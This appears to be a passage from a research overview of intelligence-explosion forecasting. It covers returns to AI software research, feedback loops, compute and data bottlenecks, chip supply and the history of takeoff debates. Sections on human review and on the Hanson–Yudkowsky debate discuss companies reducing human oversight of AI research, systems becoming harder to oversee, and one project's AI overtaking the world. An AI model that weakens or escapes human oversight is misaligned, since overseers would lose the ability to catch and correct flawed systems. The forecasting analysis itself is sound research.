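Later estimates have not settled the matter. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated returns of 1.89 (range 1.07 to 3.21) for language models, the systems most relevant here, and 1.26 (range 0.73 to 2.09) for computer vision. But their 2025 article *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* concludes that the data are weak and the models badly specified, and that targeted experiments would do more to resolve the question. One reason is that nobody knows how far a shortage of computing power for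 experiments would hold AI researchers back. Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reports conflicting results on this point from two versions of the same model.

All these estimates concern software alone. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds two other feedback loops. Progress in one area of research helps other areas, and a richer economy funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if all the loops together overcome diminishing returns, so software progress could still contribute to explosive growth even if it would slow down on its own. In the paper's simulation, which is based on trends in AI, singular growth arrives within six years if AI takes over all software research and automation in other sectors reaches 5%. Nobody has fully automated software research, so this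 does not mean an explosion is six years away. The result does weaken any argument against an explosion that relies only on low returns to software research, although feedback through factories and investment is slower than feedback through software.

### Multiplying the links in a loop

The AI version of Jones's equation assumes that AI does all the research, which is not yet true. In 2026, Cunningham, Althoff and their co-authors developed a method that also works when people and AI share the research. It uses elasticities, each of which is the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1% change in another.

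In the main loop, more efficient algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI discovers better algorithms faster. The loop's strength is the product of the elasticities along it. If 1% more efficiency raises capability by 2%, and 1% more capability speeds up discovery by 0.3%, the strength is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. A second loop runs directly from existing algorithms to new ones, since past discoveries can make the next ones easier or harder. If its strength is 0.5, the two add up to 1.1, and a total above 1 means that the acceleration sustains itself.

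Jones's equation is a special case. When AI does all the research, the main loop has a strength of λ and the short one 1−β, so the total is Ord's r. The newer method has the advantage of letting the elasticities change. A loop weakens when some other input, such as human judgement or data, starts to limit research, and it strengthens when AI takes over more of the work.

To apply the method to current AI, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition so that the product of three quantities must exceed 1:

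- **The returns to research.** They take algorithmic efficiency and research effort to have each grown about threefold a year, which makes the returns 1.
- **The effect of efficiency on capability.** They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its relationship with computing power implies an elasticity of about 6.5, so tripling efficiency adds about 7 points.
- **The effect of capability on research effort.** There is almost no direct evidence for this number, so they ask how large it would have to be.

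Each additional ECI point must raise research productivity by at least 15%, since 1 divided by 6.5 is about 0.15. With returns of 1, efficiency can triple again in the same time only if research effort also triples. The last tripling added about 7 ECI points, and seven successive gains of a little over 15% compound to about a tripling.

For comparison, they look at how much more productive AI has made Anthropic's own engineers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any productivity gain from AI. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and engineers surveyed for a 2026 Anthropic report on its Claude Mythos Preview model put their productivity gain at about fourfold. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. At that rate, 7 points nearly double research effort instead of tripling it, so the loop has a little over half the strength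 it would need.

### How firm the 9% is

The fourfold figure is probably too high. It is the engineers' own estimate, and Cunningham and colleagues think it very likely overstates the truth. It also describes labour uplift, while research depends on computing power too. In a July 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that individual researchers' uplift from coding agents is plausibly more than twofold, based on an eightfold rise in the code Anthropic's staff merge each day. If the uplift were exactly twofold, each ECI point would have raised it by only about 4%.

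On the other hand, 9% is an average over a period in which AI's usefulness was rising. Suppose the first 8 points had raised productivity by only 30%. The other 8 would then have had to triple it to reach fourfold, or about 14% each, which is close to the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Their estimate also predates METR's figures of November 2026.

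The threshold is also uncertain, because it depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency has been improving. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates from 1.5-fold a year for pretraining at small scale to tenfold a year for all of AI development. The lowest estimate for pretraining at frontier scale is 2.5-fold a year. The table shows how the threshold changes with this rate, assuming research effort triples each year.

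| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Returns to research | Productivity gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.10 | 7% |

In the last row, the observed 9% is enough. Research effort may also have grown more than threefold, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort were growing fivefold a year while efficiency tripled, each point would have to add about 23%. The returns in this calculation also come from dividing one growth rate by another, the shortcut that gave a result three times too high for Stockfish. The calculation is therefore good evidence that the loop is not far above the threshold, but weaker evidence that it is below it.

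In an experiment at METR, researchers gave AI agents the task of speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, and the returns on that spending fell much more slowly. This suggests that, for now, spending more on the same agents produces little further progress once they have found the easy improvements. However, the evidence that the agents' progress levels off comes from a single run on one task, and a better model might find improvements that this one missed.

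### Accelerating at research but not at everything else

The ECI measures capability as one quantity, but the main loop requires only that AI improve at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate broad capability, which is useful in the wider economy, from narrow capability, which helps to find better algorithms and is the only kind that feeds back into the loop.

Whether broad capability also accelerates depends on how much each gain in algorithmic efficiency adds to it, and whether that amount is changing. Suppose the loops have a total strength of 1.1, so that after a tenfold rise in efficiency, efficiency grows 26% faster than before. If each further gain in efficiency now adds 37% less to broad capability, because the remaining skills depend on scarce data from the physical world, broad capability grows about 21% more slowly than before. A company could then see its scores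 on research benchmarks rise faster and faster while its models improved more and more slowly at medicine or management.

Whether progress is narrow or broad matters as much to a forecast of ASI as the 15% threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think narrow capability is more likely than broad capability to accelerate in the near term, but they also describe how narrow progress could spread. A system working only to improve its benchmark scores might discover how to learn from far fewer examples, which would help in almost every field.

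### Two conditions instead of one

Tadepalli's October 2026 model replaces the single quantity A in the AI version of Jones's equation with two effects of better technology. The first is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and the second is its efficiency, meaning how much work it does on those tasks per unit of computing power. Unlike in everyday usage, an AI that becomes better at a task it could already do counts as more efficient.

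The distinction matters because research tasks depend on one another. Even with unlimited code, a laboratory's research is limited if nobody decides what to test. In Tadepalli's main calibration, if half of all tasks still need people, free and unlimited AI labour can raise research output to only about six times what those people would achieve alone. As efficiency improves, the speed of research depends increasingly on the human tasks.

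Wider abilities alone are not enough either. If AI learns to do every task but never becomes cheaper to run, the same amount of AI labour has to cover more tasks. The total workforce stays the same while ideas get harder to find, so progress slows.

An acceleration therefore has to meet two conditions:

- λη > β
- λμ > (1−σ)β

η (eta) is the percentage by which a 1% improvement in technology raises the work done per unit of computing power. μ (mu) is the percentage by which the same improvement shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. σ (sigma) measures how well extra work on one task makes up for a lack of work on another, and at 0 it does not help at all. If AI can do every task and η is 1, only the first condition is left, and it becomes the familiar λ > β. A very high score on one condition cannot make up for failing the other.

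Tadepalli turns each condition into a ratio that must exceed 1. For the efficiency condition, he divides the growth rate of AI's efficiency at fixed tasks (about 2.5-fold a year) by the growth rate of staff at leading laboratories (about 2.4-fold a year). The result is 1.07, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52.

The share of tasks is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of research tasks. He uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Since 2023 the horizon has doubled about every 131 days, and he attributes 46% of that growth to better software. From the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, he calculates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that people still have to do. The resulting ratio is 3.45, with a 95% range of 0.60 to 8.22.

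When Tadepalli drew all the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49% of cases. In another 37%, AI learned new tasks fast enough but its efficiency improved too slowly. He warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs. The finding that efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80% of cases is more robust. Learning how fast efficiency actually improves would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than learning everything else in the model.

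The comfortable ratio for the share of tasks is less certain than it seems. Only 15 tasks in the sample took people longer than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours. When Tadepalli includes tasks as short as one hour, each doubling of the horizon automates only about 30% of the remaining work. The data include nothing close to months of work on an uncertain research direction, which may be the last work that people hand over to AI. His model also errs in the other direction, because it never allows AI research to become fully automated and treats superhuman research judgement only as extra efficiency.

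### Why the two 2026 results differ

Cunningham and colleagues find the loop too weak at present, when people still do much of the research and a better model improves only part of the process. Tadepalli examines what would eventually happen if efficiency and the share of tasks kept responding to research as they have so far, and both of his conditions hold in about half of his random draws. A laboratory could therefore fall short of the 15% threshold today and still be on a path that meets both of Tadepalli's conditions.

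Both calculations share a weakness in what they assume about fixed computing power. Tadepalli cites an analysis in which algorithms for language models became 6,930 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose full benefit appears only at large scale accounted for a factor of about 2,700, leaving a factor of 2.6 that did not depend on scale. If developers stopped adding chips, most of this progress might stop. Cunningham and colleagues suggest in reply that researchers may have looked for algorithms that suit large computers because their computers kept growing, and that AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would look for algorithms that make better use of it. Frontier AI research has never had a period of constant computing power that could test this.

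Most of the central estimates for AI software are so close to 1 that the data cannot show whether the true value is above or below it. This uncertainty may matter less than it seems for a forecast of the next few years. If the first doubling takes 6 months, ten doublings take 56 months when λ exceeds β by 0.02 and 64 months when it falls short by 0.02. Shortening the first doubling from 6 months to 5 changes the total by more than that difference.

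## Estimating how fast each step can go

Jones's equation treats progress as continuous, as if every AI researcher became more productive the moment somebody found a better algorithm. But improvements arrive in steps, because somebody has to find a better method, test it, train a system that uses it and put that system to work. Ord calls the time for one such round the generation time, a term borrowed from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. He compares the delay to a microphone 30 metres from its loudspeaker, where feedback builds up in jumps a tenth of a second apart because sound takes that long to cross the gap. A continuous equation describes this feedback well because the jumps are too close together for anyone to hear them separately. It can mislead when applied to AI development, where steps can last months or years.

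### Doublings that take half as long each time

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described how AI could make the cost of computing fall at an accelerating rate. The cost was then halving about every four years. He assumed that the rate of decline was proportional to the number of computer scientists, so once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, the cost would halve every two years. The same money would then buy more artificial scientists, who would cut the cost faster still.

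In Solomonoff's equations, growth becomes infinite after 4.6 years if one year's spending, at starting prices, buys AI equivalent to the whole human computer science community. With a tenth of that spending it takes 11.1 years, and with a hundredth it takes 21.5. He wrote that infinities in science usually show that the equations are breaking down, but he thought a hundredfold expansion within the 11 years very likely.

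Ord retells the idea with simpler numbers. The first doubling of computing speed takes 2 years. The AI researchers run on these computers, so they then work twice as fast and finish the next doubling in 1 year, the one after in 6 months, and so on. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds 4, so infinitely many doublings finish within 4 years.

Now suppose that no doubling can take less than 3 months, because people need that long to make and install new machines. The first four doublings still take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and 3 months, so after 3.75 years computers are 16 times as fast as at the start. From then on, every doubling takes 3 months, and computers become 16 times as fast each year. The table compares this minimum with others.

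| Shortest possible doubling | Growth settles at | Time to a thousandfold gain | Time to a millionfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | Never settles | Just under 4 years | Just under 4 years |
| 3 months | 16 times a year | 5.25 years | 7.75 years |
| 6 months | 4 times a year | 7 years | 12 years |
| 1 year | 2 times a year | 11 years | 21 years |

For the first 3.75 years, an observer could not tell the top two rows apart by watching progress and would need to know how long it takes to make and install the machines.

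### When growth has a vertical asymptote

Ord describes a chain with two lists of numbers, one for the capability reached after each step and one for the time each step takes. He proves that growth is singular, meaning that it reaches infinity at a finite date, only if two conditions both hold:

- **The Zeno condition.** The steps shrink so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time.
- **The boundlessness condition.** Capability eventually passes every level if the chain runs for enough steps.

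Steps of 1 year, ½ a year, ⅓, ¼ and so on fail the Zeno condition because their total grows without limit, even though the steps shrink towards zero. When the condition fails, no gain per step is large enough to compensate, because only a finite number of finite gains can happen before any given date. When it holds, even small and shrinking gains can be enough.

Two of Ord's examples show that whether growth is singular, meaning that it reaches infinity in a finite time, has little to do with its speed over the next few years. In the first, the steps take 1 year, ½, ⅓ and so on, and each step multiplies capability A by 2 to the power A. Capability starts at 1 and rises to 2, then 8, then 2,048 after 1.8 years, and the next step takes it to a number with more than 600 digits, but this growth is not singular. In the second, the steps shrink very slightly faster and add only 1, ½, ⅓ and so on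 to capability. This growth is singular, although capability has not tripled after 1.8 years and reaches infinity only after about 101 years.

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that the generation time can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI agent can redesign its own harness in seconds, but better pretraining takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology takes decades. The quick changes affect only a small part of what makes AI good at research, so their gains probably run out soon if everything else stays the same.

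When generation time has a lower limit, the outcome depends on the gain per step. If each step adds the same percentage, growth eventually becomes exponential, as in the table. If the percentages keep rising, growth eventually overtakes every exponential but has no vertical asymptote, meaning it never becomes infinite at a finite time. Equations like those used to estimate returns to research exclude this possibility, because in them any growth faster than exponential has such an asymptote. Ord argues that once a model includes the length of the steps, very fast growth without an asymptote becomes the default.

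He sketches how an explosion might then unfold. Capability first grows exponentially at the speed of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, the generation time falls and the growth rate rises. Once the generation time can't fall any further, growth continues at a much faster exponential rate, then levels off at a ceiling. That ceiling might be far below the limits of intelligence itself, for example because neural networks or the available training data restrict what a system can achieve.

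A rising growth rate therefore does not show that a singularity is approaching. If capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the third and so on, it would rise about 310-fold in a year but would not become infinite at any finite date. Measurements over a limited period cannot settle whether a singularity is coming, because both of Ord's conditions concern the whole future course of the chain. If AI crossed the 15% threshold of Cunningham and colleagues, that would be evidence for a longer acceleration but not proof. Ord suggests that governments might require leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

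### Singularities that depend on the measure

Progress can be linear on one scale of ability and exponential on another. In chess, for example, a linear rise in a player's Elo rating is an exponential rise in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. The choice of scale matters less to whether growth is singular, meaning that it passes every level by some finite date. If a quantity does this, so does its logarithm, and vice versa, so switching between the two cannot create or remove a singularity.

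Other measures are not tied together in this way. Suppose a developer records the average time a system works between mistakes, and it rises from 10 hours to 100, then 1,000, and reaches infinity on a certain date. Over the same period, the system's success rate on one-hour tasks rises from about 90% to 99%, then 99.9%, and finally 100%. The first measure has a singularity, while the second shows that the system has stopped making mistakes on tasks of this kind. Conversely, a percentage score would level off even if the ability behind it grew without limit, because the score cannot exceed 100.

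If a forecast's curve turns vertical, its relevance to ASI depends on what the curve measures. Ord warns that METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like the time between mistakes. A system with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of computer task that METR tests, but it might still be poor at creative work or at learning from a few examples, and another system might be far more capable. Similarly, an AI with unlimited effective compute might still be weak at tasks where nobody has a clear way to score its answers.

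### What training runs do to a fast forecast

Chan and colleagues estimate how quickly progress could speed up once AI does all the research. They average Ho and Whitfill's results for three fields of AI and assume that software efficiency at first doubles in 4.5 months. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today. The estimate assumes that returns to research stay at their historical level and that no other bottleneck appears.

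By then a doubling takes only 15 days, whereas frontier training runs can take three months or more. If improved AI researchers enter service only once every three months, and their output stays constant in between, the roughly 500-fold improvement that took 17 months takes about 27 with the same returns. At 19 months, when the continuous equation reaches infinity, the AI researchers in the quarterly version are only about 18 times as productive as at the start. Progress in the quarterly version still speeds up, because each new system is a bigger improvement than the last. The first is 40% better than its predecessor, and the tenth is about five times better.

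Developers can shorten the wait for a better model by repeatedly improving an existing one through post-training, without a new pretraining run, or by making training more efficient. But they have to choose how to use each gain in efficiency. If training becomes three times as efficient, a developer whose training runs took three months can produce an equally good model in one month or a better one in three. Chan and colleagues say that it is unclear how much these workarounds can help, and that there is no direct evidence on how much slow processes would hold back progress.

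Their 17-month estimate also depends on a generous assumption about how much adding researchers speeds up progress. The averages they use imply a λ of 1.4, which means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, even though some of them will duplicate one another's work. With the same returns but the λ of 0.4 from Epoch AI's GATE model, the tenfold pace would take about four and a half years.

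### Labour without enough experiments

Experiments may limit the pace more than training runs do. A laboratory with a million AI researchers but no additional chips would have many more ideas to test with the same computing power. How much the extra researchers help depends on how well thinking can replace experiments.

Economists describe this with a formula that combines two inputs. Here L is research labour, E is the computing power available for experiments, and both start at 1 and have equal weight:

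research output = (½ E^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily labour and experiments can replace each other, whereas in Tadepalli's conditions it relates one research task to another. If σ is 1, the formula reduces to √(E × L), which economists call Cobb–Douglas. Ten times the labour with fixed compute multiplies output by √10, or about 3.2. If σ is one half, the formula becomes 1 / (½/E + ½/L), and the same increase in labour multiplies output by 1 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. The compute term stays at 0.5 however much labour is added, so output can't rise above twice its starting level.

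| σ | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.583 | 4.6 | 330 | None |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | None |
| 0.893 | 2.9 | 16 | About 325 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In Whitfill and Wu's analysis, the condition for an explosion on fixed hardware depends on σ. If σ is above 1, the returns to research must exceed 1, which is the familiar condition. If σ is exactly 1 and the weights are equal, the returns must exceed 2, because each increase in labour counts for only half as much. Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for language models, 1.89, would fall just short of that. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to become easier to find as the field advances, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

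The table shows why this last result matters less than it seems when σ is close to 1. At σ = 0.893, growth cannot explode forever, but a thousand times the labour still produces 16 times the output, which is still far below the ceiling. At σ = 0.5, the bottleneck takes effect almost immediately.

### Why Whitfill and Wu get two answers

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies respond to such a change by buying much more compute per employee, compute and researchers can probably replace each other easily. The baseline estimate of σ is 2.58, which implies that when wages double relative to the price of compute, companies use about six times as much compute per employee.

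The other version of their model uses the number of experiments instead of raw computing power. An idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so researchers may need to test it near the size of the frontier models. Whitfill and Wu therefore count experiments by dividing research compute by the compute used for training. Computing power became cheaper per unit, but frontier models grew so much that the price of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still devoted a growing share of their spending to compute, which suggests that researchers are of little use without experiments. The estimate of σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

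The disagreement is about what researchers need more of as models grow, and the data are too weak to resolve it. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024, that it was one third of training compute at every company in every year. This assumption holds the number of frontier experiments constant, and they acknowledge that their second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. It also means that the second version partly uses training compute to explain research compute per employee, which they had calculated from training compute. The one-third figure is also hard to reconcile with the estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year, although the two sources may distinguish training from experiments differently.

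When Whitfill and Wu varied their data and methods, the experiments version still gave values near or below zero. The baseline was less stable, giving 1.49 for the years from 2020 and 0.89 when they calculated the price of compute differently. Another reason to doubt the baseline is that accounting for the size of training runs completely changed the estimate, which should not have happened if raw computing power were the right input.

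Better research could ease the bottleneck. If a test at one thousandth of frontier size predicts the result at full size, the same chips support a thousand times as many useful experiments. Such extrapolation already works for some questions, and Chan and colleagues think more research could plausibly improve it. A single improvement wouldn't remove the bottleneck, though. AI researchers would have to keep finding ways to learn from smaller and smaller tests. More efficient algorithms don't help by themselves, because they make experiments and frontier models more efficient in the same proportion.

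Companies could get much better evidence. Cunningham and colleagues propose giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and comparing their progress. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Data

AI companies also need training data. Chan and colleagues report that internet data is growing too slowly to support even the present rate of progress beyond 2028. People will also struggle to write useful examples for systems that are more capable than they are. Developers have responded with synthetic data and with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check.

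How much time this gains depends on the kind of data. To Cunningham and colleagues, better filtering of pretraining text looks like a one-time boost. The supply of post-training data may be easier to expand, and AI systems could help design the tasks. Because AI research is easy to check, a shortage of data would probably slow progress in other fields first.

### Human review

Human checking is a slow step of the kind Thorstad warns about, and Anthropic has already encountered this problem in code review. Companies can respond by checking less. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, in March 2026 AI did 1% of the company's research and development work with people supervising it only in broad outline, and by August that share had reached 26%.

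Human oversight slows each step, but unlike a shortage of chips, it is partly a matter of choice. Any forecast of speed therefore depends partly on what people decide to allow. Reducing oversight is risky because a flawed system that escapes notice could pass its flaws on to its successors. Chan and colleagues describe reliable oversight by AI as an unsolved problem and say that recent systems have become harder to oversee. A company or government can also lengthen the steps deliberately. Chan and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider limiting how far capabilities may rise within a given period, and Ord mentions enforced pauses at certain levels of capability.

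### Chip supply

Models of a software explosion usually hold the number of chips fixed, but it is growing fast. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that the world's total AI computing power has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. Sales are growing more slowly. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Epoch AI, which publishes both estimates, says these sales grew by a factor of roughly 6 in 2023. If sales keep growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, the growth of the total will eventually slow to the same rate.

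With this growth, research output could keep rising even under a compute bottleneck. If σ is one half and labour is unlimited, research output is always twice the compute available for experiments, so the two grow at the same rate. Even if thinking were a poor substitute for testing, a laboratory that enlarged its stock of chips 2.5 times a year could increase its research output 2.5 times a year. The growth rate would stay constant, and diminishing returns would still reduce the progress that came from the research.

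AI labour can expand faster than the chips it runs on. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew nearly twice as much as its raw computing power. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the growth in raw computing power at 2.6-fold. If a laboratory's labour grew 4.6-fold and its experiments 2.6-fold, its output would rise 3.5-fold with an elasticity σ of 1 and 3.3-fold with a σ of one half. The elasticity therefore makes almost no difference in an ordinary year. It becomes decisive when labour grows far more than compute, as it would if AI suddenly took over the remaining human work. This may also be why past data provide so little evidence about the elasticity.

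A leading company's computing power can grow faster than the world's supply if the company takes a larger share. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, while the global stock tripled in 2025, and that the top laboratories still do not use much of the world's AI compute. But a company can't increase its share indefinitely. If it held a tenth of the total and grew fourfold a year while the total grew 2.5-fold, it would hold all of it within five years.

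Research also has to compete with paying customers for computing power. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. These pressures make it unlikely that chips will arrive much faster than they do now, at least until AI speeds up chip production.

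### Lambert's "lossy self-improvement"

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects many small frictions to add up. In *Lossy self-improvement*, a March 2026 essay in his newsletter Interconnects, he accepts that models are becoming central to building their successors. But he argues that each round loses part of its gain, and that adding agents and compute increases the losses.

One limit on automated research is that it works best when the goal is to improve a single number, such as a model's prediction error. Lambert says that the best human researchers make many ideas work together, and that gaining the last 1–3% of performance is over 90% of the challenge in good post-training. Another limit is that copies of one model tend to propose similar solutions. People can also direct only so many agents. A researcher can usefully direct three or four, and some can manage 30 or 40, but few could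 think of 300 tasks a day. Finally, company leaders have to divide scarce compute among rival projects, and Lambert doubts they would leave billions of dollars' worth of it to AI systems working alone.

The objection that it is hard to improve a model in many respects at once is serious, because no benchmark measures broad improvement well and a narrow gain can make a model worse elsewhere. The objection that a person can direct only so many agents is weaker, since AI can also propose and rank tasks. Lambert replies that models will soon meet the same limit, but Chan and colleagues cite research in which AI sometimes predicted better than experts which ideas would succeed. Despite company politics, leaders are already moving resources quickly. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents had recently been doubling about every month.

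Lambert predicts that progress will look "more linear than exponential" in retrospect. Whether it does depends on the measure, as Ord's argument implies. A steady rise of 7 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index is linear, but each 7-point rise corresponds to about three times as much effective compute. Lambert's prediction is clearer if it means that the pace will not keep rising. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed is consistent with this, because Lambert expected a burst of rapid progress in 2026 as researchers used their new tools to collect the easy gains. The pace could still be very fast after it stops rising. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast and the curve otherwise kept its shape, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human rate.

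## Judging whether progress would jump or stay continuous

Even if each step takes several months, a chain could go from ordinary ability to superintelligence in a single step, because the length of a step limits how often the chain can improve but not how much it can improve at once. Forecasters discuss this possibility as part of "takeoff", which AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, describes as AI going from a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one.

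### Three events that people call a fast takeoff

- **A discontinuity.** A single advance brings many years of progress at the earlier rate. If a capability index has risen 10 points a year and one new model adds 100, ten years of progress have arrived together.
- **A steep but continuous rise.** If the index gains 10 points in one year, then 20, 40 and 80, it goes a long way in four years, although each new model may be only slightly better than the one before.
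- **One project pulling far ahead.** The leader becomes much more capable than all its rivals, however smoothly it got there.

Any of these can happen without the others. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* treats discontinuous takeoff and fast, continuous takeoff as different predictions. Garfinkel (2020), in *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, likewise separates the sudden emergence of advanced AI from explosive growth afterwards, and criticizes the tendency to assume the two go together. Common definitions of takeoff refer only to speed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes to days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries.

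A steep but continuous rise can also turn a short lead in time into a large lead in efficiency. Suppose one company is three months ahead of its nearest rival. If algorithmic efficiency doubles once a year, the leader's algorithms are 19% more efficient. If it doubles every month, the same three-month lead makes them eight times as efficient.

### The 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated AI takeoff on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought that one small team's AI could overtake the rest of the world. He argued that modest changes in design can bring enormous gains in ability, since human brains are only a few times larger than chimpanzee brains and have a similar structure, yet only humans developed science. He added that a single insight can replace a great deal of trial and error, and that an AI with insights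 into its own design would use them to get better at finding more, a feedback loop that neither evolution nor human science had completed. He also expected the gains to stay local, because AI projects with different designs could not easily exchange parts.

Hanson doubted that a few insights could do so much. Most innovation consists of many small improvements, and he expected an intelligent system to need a vast stock of knowledge and specialised skills that no small team could assemble alone. Firms also buy and copy one another's advances, so a leader rarely keeps its whole advantage. His evidence was the two great accelerations in economic history, farming and industry. The first places to adopt them gained a lot, but the methods spread and no single group took over the world. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts that Hanson also expected AI to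 begin with uploaded human brains, which now looks less likely because machine learning has progressed much faster than brain uploading.

Hanson thought a third acceleration could make the world economy double within months or even weeks. The two men disagreed mainly about how concentrated the gains would be and how many ideas it would take to produce them.

Later events support parts of both positions. General learning methods have achieved far more than hand-built stores of knowledge, which fits Yudkowsky's view that a few design ideas can produce large gains. But training a frontier model takes a large organisation, enormous numbers of chips and much of civilisation's written record, and several companies have reached similar levels with similar methods. These facts fit Hanson's view better. No AI has yet built a better successor on its own, so the case they disagreed about most has not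 occurred. Capability would be more likely to become concentrated if companies stopped releasing their best models, since rivals learn much less from a model they cannot use.

### Christiano's test

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, later took over the gradualist side of the argument. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he defined takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At 3% annual growth, output doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years requires 19% annual growth, so even a "slow" takeoff would be far faster than any growth the world economy has known.

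Christiano expected the world to pass this test. He argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will probably build slightly worse versions of an extremely capable AI first. Those versions would transform the economy and military power almost as much as the extremely capable AI would. Growth should therefore become very rapid before superintelligence arrives, so a slow takeoff would bring large effects sooner than a fast one.

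*A slow takeoff might still look fast* shows how steep a "slow" takeoff could be. It assumes that AI labour can replace human labour perfectly, so world output is the sum of what the two produce. If AI output triples every year, total output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 100% to 300% of human output. Over the previous four years, AI output rose from almost nothing to match human output. Together with ordinary human growth, this more than doubled the total, so the takeoff counts as slow. If AI output instead grows tenfold a year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI produces only an eighth as much as humans. The previous four years added little more than that eighth to total output, so the takeoff does not count as slow.

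A comment on the same page, apparently by Christiano, raises his estimate of the chance of failing from 30% to between 40% and 50%.

Failing the test is poor evidence that AI capability jumped, because the test also measures how widely people use AI. A company could develop superintelligence within months while hospitals, builders and regulators were still adapting to the previous year's models. The world would then fail the test even if capability had risen smoothly.

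### Jumps in the history of technology

Christiano's claim that worse versions come first applies to technology in general, so historical records can test it. AI Impacts looked for exceptions in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020). According to AI Impacts (2019), its researchers collected about ninety suggestions of abrupt change from acquaintances, online questions, a public bounty and image searches for steep graphs. They examined 38 trends, chosen partly because good data existed and largely because a jump seemed likely.

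The researchers measured each jump in years. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. If a new invention takes it to 800, the gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. Five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. Subtracting the time that passed keeps the researchers from counting catching up after a long lull as a jump. They then judged whether each jump was robust, meaning it clearly broke with an established trend rather than a noisy or sparse one.

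The search found 88 jumps worth at least ten years of progress, including 39 worth at least a century. Only 14 of those 39 were robust, and ten events caused all 14.

| Event | Measure | Years of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| The steamship Great Eastern, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
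| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | Over 100 |
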